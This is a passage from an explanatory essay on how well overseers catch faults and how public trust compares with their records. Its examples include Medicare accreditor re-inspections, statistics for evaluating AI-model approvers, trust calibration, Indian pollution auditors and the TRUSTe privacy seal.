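The table shows this and other results. The 1995 figures come from *HCFA surveys the surveyors*, a trade-press article that uses CMS's former name, and the 2000–2002 figures come from GAO. The rest come from CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), the agency's latest. The last column gives the number of facilities where the accreditor missed at least one deficiency, divided by the number of deficient facilities.

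| Facilities and fiscal year | Re-inspected | Deficient | Accreditor missed something | Official rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, 1995 | 89 | 21 | 15 | 17% | 71% |
| Hospitals, 2000–2002 | 500 | 157 | 123 | 25% | 78% |
| Hospitals, 2019 | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 88% |
| Hospitals, 2020 (to 4 March) | 40 | 19 | 18 | 45% | 95% |
| Surgery centres, 2019 | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 88% |
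| Home health agencies, 2019 | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 88% |
| Hospices, 2019 | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 100% |

Accreditors missed the same share of serious deficiencies at home health agencies as at hospitals in 2019. The official rate made them look five times better at home health agencies because those agencies had fewer serious deficiencies to miss, mainly because they treat patients at home and so have no building that could fail a fire inspection.

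An 88% miss rate can include hospitals where accreditors found some of the deficiencies, because CMS counted a single missed deficiency against the accreditor even if it had found all the others. At five psychiatric hospitals in 2020, for instance, the official miss rate was 100%, although the Joint Commission, the largest hospital accreditor, had found some of the same problems as the state at every one. When GAO counted individual deficiencies instead of hospitals, the Joint Commission's miss rate fell from 78% to 69%. On the other hand, CMS gave accreditors credit for noticing a serious problem even if they had graded it as minor.

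The 60-day gap also makes accreditors look worse. If an accreditor catches a serious problem and the hospital fixes it before state inspectors arrive, the catch isn't counted. The Joint Commission raised this objection to GAO's audit. In 2019, state inspectors found nothing serious at 51 of the 99 hospitals. If accreditors had caught problems at 20 of these, and the hospitals had fixed them in time, the miss rate would be 42/68, or 62%. If this had happened at all 51, the rate would be 42/99, or 42%. So repairs could explain much of the miss rate, but they could not bring it near zero. Excluding problems that arose during the 60 days might lower it further, although CMS already tried to exclude these.

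The state inspectors were not very consistent either. Between 2000 and 2002, they found serious deficiencies in over 45% of inspections in California, Illinois and Ohio, less than 10% in Florida and New York, and none in Louisiana. Hospitals probably don't differ that much between states. Because the inspectors found no serious deficiencies in Louisiana, an accreditor could not have scored badly there, whatever it overlooked.

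A single rate also combines results from different tasks. In early fiscal 2020, the Joint Commission's official rate was 8% for health and safety requirements such as infection control and 35% for the physical environment, which is largely fire safety. A patient might reasonably trust the Joint Commission more on infection control than on fire safety.

Even with these flaws, re-inspection revealed problems that other evidence would not have shown. In fiscal 2021, the Joint Commission denied accreditation after only four of its 913 hospital inspections, which could mean that nearly all the hospitals were good or that the Commission was lenient. Its smaller rival DNV denied accreditation after 13 of 167. DNV may be stricter, but a quarter of its inspections were of new applicants, which accreditors must turn down if they find a serious deficiency. Later outcomes would also have looked reassuring.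 Medicare expelled only 58 of roughly 15,000 accredited facilities between January 2015 and September 2023. In a memo to state inspectors, CMS (2026) notes that some expelled facilities even kept their accreditation.

### Watching the inspectors instead

CMS suspended re-inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and will not resume them. CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), a final rule issued in June that takes effect on 16 June 2027, replaces them with direct observation. State or federal observers will accompany the accreditor's inspectors and record which required conditions the inspectors check. If the inspectors are required to check 100 conditions and the observers see them check 75, the "process disparity rate" is 25%. An accreditor with an unacceptable score will have to submit a plan of correction, which CMS can publish.

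There is a reasonable case for observing accreditors' inspections instead of repeating them. Observers see the hospital on the same day as the accreditor, so repairs and new problems can't distort the comparison. Hospitals avoid a second full inspection within 60 days, and the states, which are short of inspectors, don't have to carry one out. Observation can also show why an accreditor misses things, which can't be learned from a miss rate. In the pilot, some accreditors stuck to a timetable regardless of what they found, or used yes/no checklists where state inspectors would have investigated further. Some may have taken a facility's word that it complied without checking documents.

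Most commenters on this part of the rule wanted CMS to drop or phase out re-inspection, and CMS describes the accreditors' feedback on the pilot as very positive. This is weak evidence that observation is more accurate, because accreditors have an interest in how CMS grades them.

Unlike the miss rate, the new measure does not show whether inspections find what is wrong. An inspector who checks every condition but overlooks a serious fault in each would have a process disparity rate of 0% and a miss rate of 100%. In the pilot, which began in June 2018, the process disparity rate averaged 10% across 11 hospital visits. CMS warns against drawing broad conclusions from so few visits. Re-inspections in fiscal 2019, which overlaps with the pilot, gave a miss rate of 88%. Both rates could be right, because they measure different things. In a sample chart based on 2018 figures, for example, CMS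 listed six areas, including emergency services and radiology, where the accreditors' procedures were satisfactory but their findings were not.

People may also work more carefully when someone is watching. GAO made this criticism in 2004 of a pilot in which the Joint Commission sent observers along with its own inspectors. In CMS's pilots, the accreditors knew in advance which visits CMS would observe. CMS had worried that they would send their best teams, but concluded that they had not because it rarely saw the same inspectors twice. Ordinary inspectors may still have tried harder than usual. The rule requires future observations to be a surprise to the accreditor too, but CMS adds that scheduling problems may keep it from always enforcing this.

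CMS could have kept both methods, as it proposed in 2024. It could also ask observers to list the serious faults they find before seeing the accreditor's findings, which would give a miss rate without the 60-day gap. Under the final rule, the main remaining evidence of what accreditors overlook will come from complaint investigations, which depend on someone noticing and reporting a problem.

### How many cases are enough

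An overseer can have a clean record even if its approvals are unsafe. Suppose an evaluator has approved 50 AI models and none has caused a disaster. If each approved model has a probability p of causing one, the chance that n models in a row cause none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a run is about 3/n (the rule of three). For 50 models, this is 6%, or a disaster in about one of every 17 releases. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 releases without a disaster.

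Even this assumes that all the models are alike and that people would notice every disaster. If people notice only half, the upper limit doubles to 12%. And if the next model is much more capable than the previous 50, their record is a poor guide to it.

A clean record is also very weak evidence that an evaluator is good at its job. If all 50 models were safe, an evaluator that approved everything without looking would have the same record. To estimate how often an evaluator misses unsafe models, we need cases where the model was unsafe.

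We need a lot of them to compare two good overseers. Suppose one has a miss rate of 5% and the other 15%, so that the second lets through three times as many deficient models. With the usual settings (a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one), the number of deficient cases required for each overseer is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 137.

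A slightly more exact formula gives 140 deficient models. If one model in ten is deficient, someone would have to re-inspect about 1,400 models per overseer. By comparison, Medicare's largest annual sample, in fiscal 2016, was 373 facilities of all kinds across all its accreditors.

Medicare's data on individual accreditors covered too few hospitals to rank them. In the last two years of re-inspection, CMS recorded that DNV had missed something at all nine of its deficient hospitals and the Joint Commission at 47 of 54, or 87%. The difference may be due to chance, because an accreditor with a miss rate of 87% would miss something at all nine hospitals about 29% of the time.

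A small sample is enough to identify a very poor overseer. About ten deficient cases per overseer can distinguish a miss rate of 20% from one of 80%. Seeded tests, which use deliberately planted faults, are therefore attractive for AI, where there are few models to re-inspect. If an evaluator finds none of ten planted faults, it almost certainly misses more than 70% of faults of that kind.

### What incident counts leave out

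When re-inspections and seeded tests are lacking, people often judge overseers by the number of reported incidents. That number depends on both how many incidents happen and what share of them people report, so it can rise even when incidents fall. If harmful incidents fall from 100 to 80 a year while a new hotline raises the share reported from 30% to 60%, reports rise from 30 to 48, and the regulator that set up the hotline would seem to have made things worse. Growing use also raises the count, since twice as many users will produce about twice as many incidents even if the product is no more dangerous.

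Medicare's complaint investigations show how much a count can depend on the overseer's effort. CMS carried out 4,090 investigations at accredited facilities in fiscal 2019, 576 in 2020 and 3,778 in 2021. The number dropped after CMS restricted investigations in March 2020 to complaints of immediate danger. At hospitals, the most common serious finding, a violation of patients' rights, fell only from 137 cases to 117, but rose from roughly 4 to 25 per 100 investigations. Depending on the measure, hospitals became much safer, slightly safer or far more dangerous, but the change in which complaints CMS investigated could explain all three trends.

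Harms that an overseer prevents don't appear in any count. If a regulator persuades a lab to fix a dangerous fault before release, the public sees nothing except perhaps a delay. The prospect of a check can also make labs more careful, which can make the overseer look worse. Suppose 100 deficient models arrive each year, of which 80 have obvious faults that the overseer always catches and 20 have subtle ones that it misses half the time. It misses ten of the 100, or 10%. If labs start fixing the obvious faults themselves, only the 20 subtle cases arrive. The overseer still misses ten, but its miss rate is now 50%. One way to estimate how much harm an overseer prevents is to introduce inspections in some places before others, ideally in random order, and compare the harm.

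People judge a decision more harshly once they know it ended badly. Suppose an evaluator approves 100 models and correctly puts the risk of serious harm from each at 1%. There is a 63% chance that at least one will cause serious harm. If one does, investigators will go through its file and probably find a warning sign, such as an odd test result that nobody followed up. The files of 40 harmless models might contain the same sign, however damning it may look. A fairer inquiry would remove the outcome from the file, mix the file with those of similar models that caused no trouble, and ask reviewers which models they would have rejected. If they can't pick out the harmful one, the evidence at the time was probably less clear than it seemed afterwards.

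## How trust and track record are compared

Even when researchers know how much people trust each overseer and how good each overseer is, they still have to define what counts as a match. Trust can be right on average but wrong about every overseer, or it can rank the overseers correctly but be far too high for all of them. Engineers faced this problem earlier with machines such as autopilots, and most of their terms also apply to institutions.

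### Calibration, resolution and specificity

The vocabulary for comparing trust with track record comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on why people rely on machines when they shouldn't and reject machines that would help them. In one case, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another, workers at paper mills rejected automated controllers.

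Calibration is how closely people's trust in a machine matches its capability. Resolution is how well differences in trust follow differences in capability, so it is poor when people trust excellent and bad machines about equally. Specificity is whether people direct their trust to the particular function (functional specificity) and time (temporal specificity) for which the machine deserves it.

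For an institution, we can replace capability with trustworthiness. This is a modest extension, because Lee and See based their account partly on research about trust between people and within organisations. The main difference is that people get less feedback about institutions. An operator sees a machine succeed or fail many times a day, but the parent may never find out whether a certifier was right, so experience does much less to correct her trust.

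For four hypothetical overseers, the table shows what share of the AI models they approve are sound and what share the public expects to be sound.

| Overseer | Approvals that are sound | What the public expects | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | −35 |
| B | 90% | 70% | −20 |
| C | 70% | 90% | +20 |
| D | 60% | 95% | +35 |

The public ranks the overseers in the reverse order of their track records, and the average gap between trust and track record, ignoring the signs, is 27.5 points. A study of trust in "AI oversight" as a whole would miss this, because both columns average 78.75%. A parent who relies on the approval she trusts most will choose a model approved by D, and 40% of the models D approves are deficient, compared with 5% of A's. She would do better if she knew nothing about how the overseers differ. If the public expected 78.75% from every overseer, its trust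 would have no resolution, but the average gap would be only 13.75 points.

A standard formula separates the kinds of error. If "spread" means the standard deviation across overseers, and r is the correlation between trust and merit, then

mean squared gap = (difference in averages)² + (difference in spreads)² + 2 × (spread of trust) × (spread of merit) × (1 − r).

In the example, the averages and the spreads are equal and r is −0.98, so all of the error comes from the last term. A different public might expect 45%, 40%, 20% and 10%. It would rank the overseers correctly (r = 1) but be 50 points too pessimistic about each, so all of its error would come from the first term. That public needs to learn that overseers are better than it thinks, while the public in the table needs to learn which overseers have better track records. A campaign for more trust in AI oversight would not help the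 public in the table. If the campaign raised trust in all four overseers by five points, the average gap would still be 27.5 points.

Averages can also hide a lack of specificity. Suppose an overseer's approvals are sound 95% of the time for cyberattack risks and 61% of the time for child safety, with equal numbers of approvals in each area. A public that expects 78% for everything is right on average but off by 17 points in each area. Temporal specificity would mean, for example, that trust falls when an evaluator loses its experienced testers rather than two years later, when the first scandal breaks.

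*Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, a more recent review by Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024), counts trust in a system as calibrated only if every user's trust matches the system's trustworthiness in every scenario. No real public will ever meet that standard, so it is more useful to ask how large the mismatches are and where they occur.

A public can be trusting without being gullible. Lee and See cite research in which people inclined to trust others predicted who would prove trustworthy better than suspicious people did. In one experiment where the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about machines noticed 53% of its failures, compared with 19% for low scorers.

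### The missing common scale

The invented example works because both columns are percentages of the same thing. Real polls and track records measure different things. When a quarter of Americans report at least some confidence in the government to regulate AI, that figure is a share of people, whereas a 30% miss rate is a share of deficient cases. Subtracting one from the other would be meaningless, and the miss rate doesn't determine what percentage of the public should have "some" confidence in the regulator.

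Rankings can still be compared, because they need no units. If people trust overseer C more than overseer B, but seeded tests show that B catches more faults, then trust doesn't match performance, whatever scales were used. The polls and tests must cover the same task, though, and there must be enough overseers that the rankings are unlikely to match by chance. Four overseers can be ranked in 24 ways, so a public that guessed at random would get the whole order right about 4% of the time. With three overseers, the chance rises to about 17%.

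Researchers can also measure how trust responds to news. A pollster could ask the same question before and after an overseer's re-inspection results come out. Or she could tell half of a sample that an evaluator had missed one of ten planted faults, and the other half that it had missed seven. If both halves trusted the evaluator equally, their trust would have little to do with its record. If the second half trusted it less, that would show that people can use such evidence, but not that their trust was at the right level beforehand.

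The comparison has to check how trust responds both when an institution's performance worsens and when it improves. Liebherr and colleagues report that in some studies, people reacted more strongly when an automated system became less reliable than when it improved by a similar amount. If people treat institutions the same way, trust might fall by four points after a bad year and rise by two after a good one. After ten years alternating between good and bad, trust in an overseer would have fallen by ten points even though the overseer was no worse than before.

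Surveys could get round the problem of scale by asking for probabilities. A question might read:

> Imagine 100 AI chatbots that [overseer] approved as safe for children in the past year. Independent experts now test all 100 again, as thoroughly as they can. In how many would they find a serious danger to children that was already there when [overseer] approved the chatbot? Please give a number from 0 to 100, or say that you have no idea.

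If people estimated on average that 20 of 100 approved chatbots were dangerous, and a re-inspection found five, the public would be too pessimistic by 15 chatbots in 100. The poll question specifies one overseer, one task and one period, excludes dangers that arose after the approval, and includes a "don't know" option. To compare the public's estimate with the miss rate, the pollster would instead have to ask how many of 100 dangerous chatbots the overseer would approve.

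Researchers should calculate the gap between trust and track record for each person before averaging. If half the public says 0 and half says 40, the average is 20, even though nobody believes 20. A question about 100 chatbots also can't distinguish one failure in 100 from one in 1,000, a difference that matters a great deal for some decisions.

### When to rely on someone

How good an overseer has to be depends on what is at stake. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist James Coleman treats placing trust like placing a bet. In one of his examples, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned Hambros, a London merchant bank, because a shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash. A banker there arranged the payment within minutes, without a contract.

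Three quantities matter in such a decision: the probability p that the other party is trustworthy, the gain G if it is, and the loss L if it isn't. According to Coleman, a rational person who neither likes nor dislikes risk should rely on the other party when

pG > (1 − p)L,

which is the same as p > L/(L + G). The bank could lose £200,000, while its gain was future business of uncertain value. If that business was worth £10,000, the banker needed to be more than 95% sure of the shipowner. If it was worth £1,000, he needed to be more than 99.5% sure.

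| Possible loss compared with possible gain | p must be above | Bad approvals must be rarer than |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 9 times as large | 90% | 1 in 10 |
| 99 times as large | 99% | 1 in 100 |
| 999 times as large | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |

For someone deciding whether to use an approved product, p is the chance that the approval is sound. If a bad chatbot would do a child five times as much harm as a good one would do good, a parent should accept an approved chatbot only when p is above 83%. Relying on overseer A gives an average result of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 5 = +0.70, and relying on D gives 0.60 × 1 − 0.40 × 5 = −1.40. The misinformed public turns down A's chatbots and accepts D's. It misses an average gain of 0.70 per decision through cynical mistrust of A and takes an average loss of 1.40 per decision through credulous trust in D.

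If a bad chatbot did only as much harm as a good one did benefit, the threshold would be 50%. The same public would then accept the approvals of all four overseers and be right each time, even though its expectations were as wrong as before. Poor calibration leads to a bad decision only when the truth and the public's belief fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

A person may reasonably refuse to rely on even a very good overseer when the possible loss is enormous. Someone who thinks a faulty model could do 1,000 times as much harm as a sound one does good needs the probability that an approved model is sound to be above 99.9%, which a short track record cannot demonstrate. A poll would probably record her as distrustful, but she might have an accurate view of the overseer and need more reliability than it can offer.

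The rule assumes that refusing has no downside. If the child will otherwise use an unchecked chatbot at a friend's house, the parent should accept a lower p. People may not follow the rule anyway. Bolle and Kaehler (2006), in *Coleman's Hypothesis on trusting behaviour and a remark on meta-studies*, reasoned that people who did would trust more often when trusting paid more on average. A meta-study of trust experiments did not confirm this, but their own experiment, with a wider range of stakes, supported it. The rule is therefore safer to use as a standard for good decisions than as a description of how people decide.

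### Whether trust in governments follows performance

Very few studies of politics have tried to measure trust and trustworthiness separately (Seyd 2024, *Measuring trust and trustworthiness in citizens' political judgements*), so direct comparisons of the two are rare even for governments. The broadest is *Trust in Government Redux* (Norris 2022), which compares surveys from about 80 societies between 2017 and 2021 with experts' ratings of their governments. Its measure of trust combines confidence in the government, parliament, parties and civil service. Norris classed societies as open if they scored above average on an index of free expression and alternative sources of information, and closed if they scored below. The table shows how closely trust followed several of the expert ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

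| Expert rating | 43 open societies | 35 closed societies |
|---|---|---|
| Good governance overall | 0.56 | −0.15 (not significant) |
| Control of corruption | 0.58 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Government effectiveness | 0.59 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Voice and accountability | 0.52 | −0.60 |
| Liberal democracy | 0.37 | −0.64 |

In open societies, people put more trust in governments that are less corrupt and more effective. In closed societies, trust has no clear relationship with corruption or effectiveness, and it is higher where the regime is more autocratic.

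A correlation of 0.56 means that the quality of governance accounts for about 31% of the variation in trust among open societies. These results concern resolution, so the correlation would be the same if every public trusted its government far too much. Norris also plots countries on the four-way table, where China, Vietnam and Tajikistan combine poor governance with very high trust, and Mexico, Lebanon and Brazil combine it with very low trust. These extreme cases are persuasive, but the label for countries near the middle depends on where someone draws the line between low and high trust, and there is no common scale for deciding where it goes.

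Norris considers three explanations for high trust in closed societies. People there may really prefer strong rulers, especially after war or economic collapse. They may be afraid to criticise the government to an interviewer, and list experiments suggest that direct questions often considerably inflate measured support for leaders in repressive states. Or they may believe censored media, and years of rapid growth may have reinforced that belief in China and Vietnam.

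Norris's surveys are some evidence against the first explanation. In ten closed societies, people trusted their government and parliament more if they thought them competent, impartial and free of corruption, with competence mattering most. They seem to want much the same things as people in open societies, but to believe, or say they believe, different facts. The data can't separate fear from misinformation, and Norris accepts that both may play a part. Schneider (2016), in *Can We Trust Measures of Political Trust?*, also asks whether such survey items measure the same thing under different regimes.

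The narrow range of government quality among closed societies could also explain some of the values near zero, but not a correlation of −0.64. Nearly all of these societies are badly governed, with Singapore the main exception, and a correlation shrinks toward zero when one of the two quantities hardly varies.

Education seems to matter too, although one of Norris's results is puzzling. The correlation between trust and overall governance was 0.78 in the 31 open societies with more educated populations, but −0.95 in the nine with less educated populations. Norris takes this contrast as support for her view that people need schooling to judge a government well. But if people can't judge, the correlation should be near zero, not strongly negative. Something else probably distinguishes those nine countries, and nine is very few to draw conclusions from.

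European studies provide better evidence on education because they compare individuals. Hakhverdian and Mayne's *Institutional Trust, Education, and Corruption* found that more educated people trust institutions less than others do where corruption is high, and more where it is low. We would expect this if education helps people see what their institutions are like, but educated people may simply mind corruption more.

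Van der Meer and Hakhverdian (2017), in *Political Trust as the Evaluation of Process and Performance*, studied 42 European countries using a survey from 2008. They found that a country's economic results had no relationship with political trust once they took corruption into account. People are arguably right to judge a government by corruption rather than the economy, because it controls its own honesty much better than it controls world markets. The equivalent for an AI regulator would be to judge it by the quality of its checks rather than by how well the AI industry is doing.

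*How procedural and economic performance shape political trust* (Schnaudt and Popa, 2023) uses European surveys from 2002 to 2018 and finds that trust followed performance more closely among people who knew and cared about politics, and among voters whose side had lost the last election. Voters whose side had won paid less attention to how well the system was working, which fits the way American trust in AI regulation shifted when the presidency changed hands.

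### How people arrive at their trust

In *Inside the 'black box'*, Seyd (2026) describes two ways people judge a political body. In calculative judgement, they gather and weigh information about its performance. In heuristic judgement, they use shortcuts such as a job title, a stereotype or a general feeling. Most people mix the two, and they use more shortcuts when information is hard to get or the matter seems unimportant. Both conditions apply when most people judge an AI evaluator.

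The evidence that people base their political trust on performance is mixed. The collapse of political trust in Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Spain after the financial crash of 2007–08 is consistent with this. But in experiments, telling people how well a government service works often changes their trust only modestly, and surveys that follow the same people for years find that their trust is very stable, or "sticky", as Seyd calls it.

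How much people's trust should change after news depends on how much evidence they already have, so trust that barely changes isn't always a mistake. Suppose two people both expect 80% of an evaluator's approvals to be sound, but one has seen the equivalent of four past cases and the other 99. If an approved model then turns out to be faulty, the usual updating rule says the first person's estimate should drop to 64% (0.8 × 4/5) and the second's only to 79% (0.8 × 99/100). Researchers who find little change in trust must therefore show that participants had little evidence beforehand before concluding that they are stubborn. People nearly always have little evidence about a new AI overseer, so their trust in it should change a lot in response to news.

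People can also mistake agreement for evidence. Coleman recalls that in the 1950s, sociology professors at Columbia University had little contact with their graduate students and relied on one another's opinions of them. One professor's praise influenced a second, whose praise influenced a third, and the first then took the third's view as independent confirmation. A student's reputation could rise sharply this way, then collapse when somebody looked at the student's work. An AI evaluator's reputation could rise and collapse in the same way if journalists, officials and labs mostly repeat one another.

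Trust may also fall when an institution has not got worse. Lockwood and Le (2026) point out in *Trust in Political Institutions and Electoral Accountability* that trust in the US Congress has dropped sharply over fifty years, with no hard evidence that the quality of politicians has declined. More members of Congress now have college degrees, and prosecutions and expulsions for corruption remain very rare. Lockwood and Le see a growing mismatch between beliefs and reality.

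That claim goes beyond the evidence. A degree is weak evidence that someone legislates well, and prosecutions can be rare because members are honest or because nobody pursues offenders. Even if quality stayed the same, trust might have been too high fifty years ago and be about right today. Coleman noticed a similar fall in American confidence in most institutions between 1966 and 1976 and suspected that investigative journalism was partly responsible, because it attracts its audience by exposing defects. If those defects were real and previously hidden, some of the lost trust had been misplaced.

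Lockwood and Le built a mathematical model of elections in which voters are unsure how good politicians generally are. In their model, bad politicians have more reason to behave well in office when voters' beliefs are more precise. Raising the average level of trust does not reliably have this effect. If the same holds for AI overseers, the public would do more to keep them honest by knowing what to expect of them than by trusting them more.

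### From countries to single agencies

Expert ratings work reasonably well for ranking governments but poorly for deciding how much trust a government deserves. The ratings are well-informed opinions, so Norris's test compares public opinion with expert opinion. If both groups form their views of a country from the same newspapers, they will agree more than they should. The liberal democracy index also measures a country's type of government, not the competence of its officials. A miss rate from re-inspection depends much less on general impressions, but no comparable measure exists for whole governments.

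The findings are also unlikely to carry over to a single AI agency. People deal with their government all their lives, through schools, taxes and the police, and hear about it daily, but few will ever deal with an AI evaluator. The correlations of 0.56 and 0.78 are therefore best read as a rough upper limit on how well the public might tell good AI overseers from bad ones.

Much of the research that Schnaudt and Popa review finds that trust in parliament, the courts, the police and other political institutions is largely one general attitude. If so, a new AI agency will start with whatever trust people have in government, which may be more or less than its work deserves. *The positive association of education with the trust in science and scientists* reports that educated people generally trust scientists more, but that in surveys covering 142 countries this link was weak or absent where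 corruption was high. This may be because distrust of government spreads to scientists. Some scientists in those countries may deserve the doubt, but others are probably doubted because of how officials behave.

Evidence is mixed on whether people rely more on mental shortcuts when judging agencies they don't know well. Seyd cites research on Californian farmers, who relied more on general impressions and stereotypes when judging unfamiliar government agencies, but a study of various American agencies found no such difference between familiar and unfamiliar ones.

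Trust in a single agency can follow its performance when the agency is prominent enough. *Trust in the European Union project and the role of ECB* describes research that attributes falling trust in the European Central Bank to its poor performance in improving the economy, while support for the euro grew and rested mainly on people's values. People evidently distinguished the bank from the currency, but the bank is unusually prominent, since its decisions affect mortgages and prices across a continent and its results are in the news every month. To find out whether people judge an AI evaluator on its own record, a pollster would have to ask about the government and the AI industry in the same survey, then check whether trust still differs between evaluators after controlling for general attitudes.

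## Why certifiers approve what they should reject

Hospitals choose and pay the accreditors that missed something serious at most of the deficient hospitals Medicare re-inspected. Firms likewise choose and pay most certifiers, as well as the auditors who check their accounts. This arrangement gives certifiers and auditors reasons to be lenient, but we also need to know how much leniency it causes and whether a different arrangement would help. An experiment with pollution auditors in India showed both for one market.

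### What the applicant pays for

Suppose a company wants a certificate for a chatbot it knows is faulty. If several certifiers offer the same certificate, the company can hire whichever seems most lenient. Shopping around helps the company even if every certifier is honest. If each of five certifiers independently has a 30% chance of overlooking the fault, and the company can try them one after another without anyone hearing about the rejections, it has an 83% chance of getting the certificate (1 − 0.7⁵).

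The certifier also wants the company to come back. Suppose the fee is $20,000 a year and a satisfied client stays for ten years. Rejecting the chatbot then costs the certifier $200,000 in future fees, and a reputation for strictness may put off other applicants. Approving it costs nothing unless the fault is discovered. If the resulting scandal would cost $2 million in fines and lost business, approval is more profitable whenever the chance of a scandal is below 10%. Without re-inspections or seeded tests, the chance is probably much lower.

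Competition on price makes the problem worse, because an applicant who only needs the certificate has no reason to pay for a thorough inspection, and a certifier that only reads documents can undercut one that tests the product. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many heavily polluting factories must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

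An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the state's pollution regulator could withdraw the firm's licence for inaccurate reports. But the regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use, so its staff barely reviewed them, and auditors who invented readings were unlikely to be punished.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to have such an audit and randomly put about half under new rules. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central pool. The flat fee was 45,000 rupees, which covered a full set of measurements and a modest profit. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.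 In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these "back-checks", ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The remaining factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges back-checked a sample of factories in both groups, without telling the auditors under the old rules that this might happen. The table shows the researchers' regression estimates of the share of readings within the legal limit.

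| Readings within the limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old rules, 44% of readings were really over the limit, and auditors reported at least 29 of those 44 as acceptable, so a rough estimate is that they missed at least 65% of violations. Under the new rules, the same estimate is at least 14%. The true rates could be higher, because a reading that an auditor wrongly put over the limit cancels out one that an auditor wrongly put under it.

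Auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Carelessness doesn't explain their errors on soot and dust from boilers. Under the old rules, they put 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

The same audit firms reported differently under the new rules, so the change can't be explained only by the rules attracting better auditors. In the second year, 15 firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Over the whole experiment, a given firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance where the new rules applied.

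The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules, mainly because the worst polluters released less into the water. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator punished factories, which gave those slightly over the limit little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

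Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but there was no comparison group without it. They doubt higher pay would have done much on its own, since an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the money regardless. They tentatively estimate that the package cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300. It ran for only two years, and over a longer period the back-checkers might have colluded with the auditors.

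The same package would be harder to run for AI. Two laboratories can measure emissions from the same chimney in the same way and compare the result with a legal limit. AI evaluators have few such limits to test against, and if two of them disagree about whether a chatbot is safe for children, it may be unclear which one should lose the bonus.

### Adverse selection and the TRUSTe seal

Leniency also affects who applies. A firm that customers already trust gains little from a certificate, while a dubious firm may gain a lot if the certificate is easy to get. Economists call this adverse selection. It can make a certificate a bad sign even if the certifier catches most of the bad applicants. Suppose 2.5% of all websites are untrustworthy, but 20% of those that apply for a certificate are. A certifier that approves 30% of the bad applicants and rejects 10% of the good ones would approve 60 bad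 sites and 720 good ones out of 1,000 applicants. Almost 8% of the approved sites would be untrustworthy, about three times the share among all websites.

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) looked for this pattern among websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer. He judged which sites deserved trust using data from SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software signed up to websites with single-use email addresses, counted the messages that followed, and installed the sites' downloads on virtual computers to check for spyware. Among roughly half a million of the most visited sites, SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy (50 of 924), compared with 2.5% of those without one (13,148 of 528,457).

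A seal should raise a user's confidence only if good sites are more likely than bad ones to have it. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones had the TRUSTe seal, so a well-informed user would have treated it as a mild warning. The difference remained when he controlled for a site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com or .org. Sites with sign-up forms or downloads have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, so he also compared those sites separately. TRUSTe's members still did worse, though the difference was smaller.

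We can't calculate TRUSTe's miss rate from these figures because we don't know how many bad sites applied. But its checks appear to have been weak. Edelman reports that TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves and had revoked only two certificates in ten years.

BBBOnLine, a rival privacy seal, evaluated applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of its 287 sites (1%) were untrustworthy. Edelman concludes that stricter checks gave this seal some value, but the evidence is thin. If BBBOnLine's members had been no better than other sites, about seven would have been untrustworthy, and the chance of finding three or fewer would have been 7%. In the comparison limited to sites with forms or downloads, its members appear worse than other sites, though the difference is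 not statistically significant. The stricter seal also did poorly as a business. When Edelman studied it, it had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed to new applicants.

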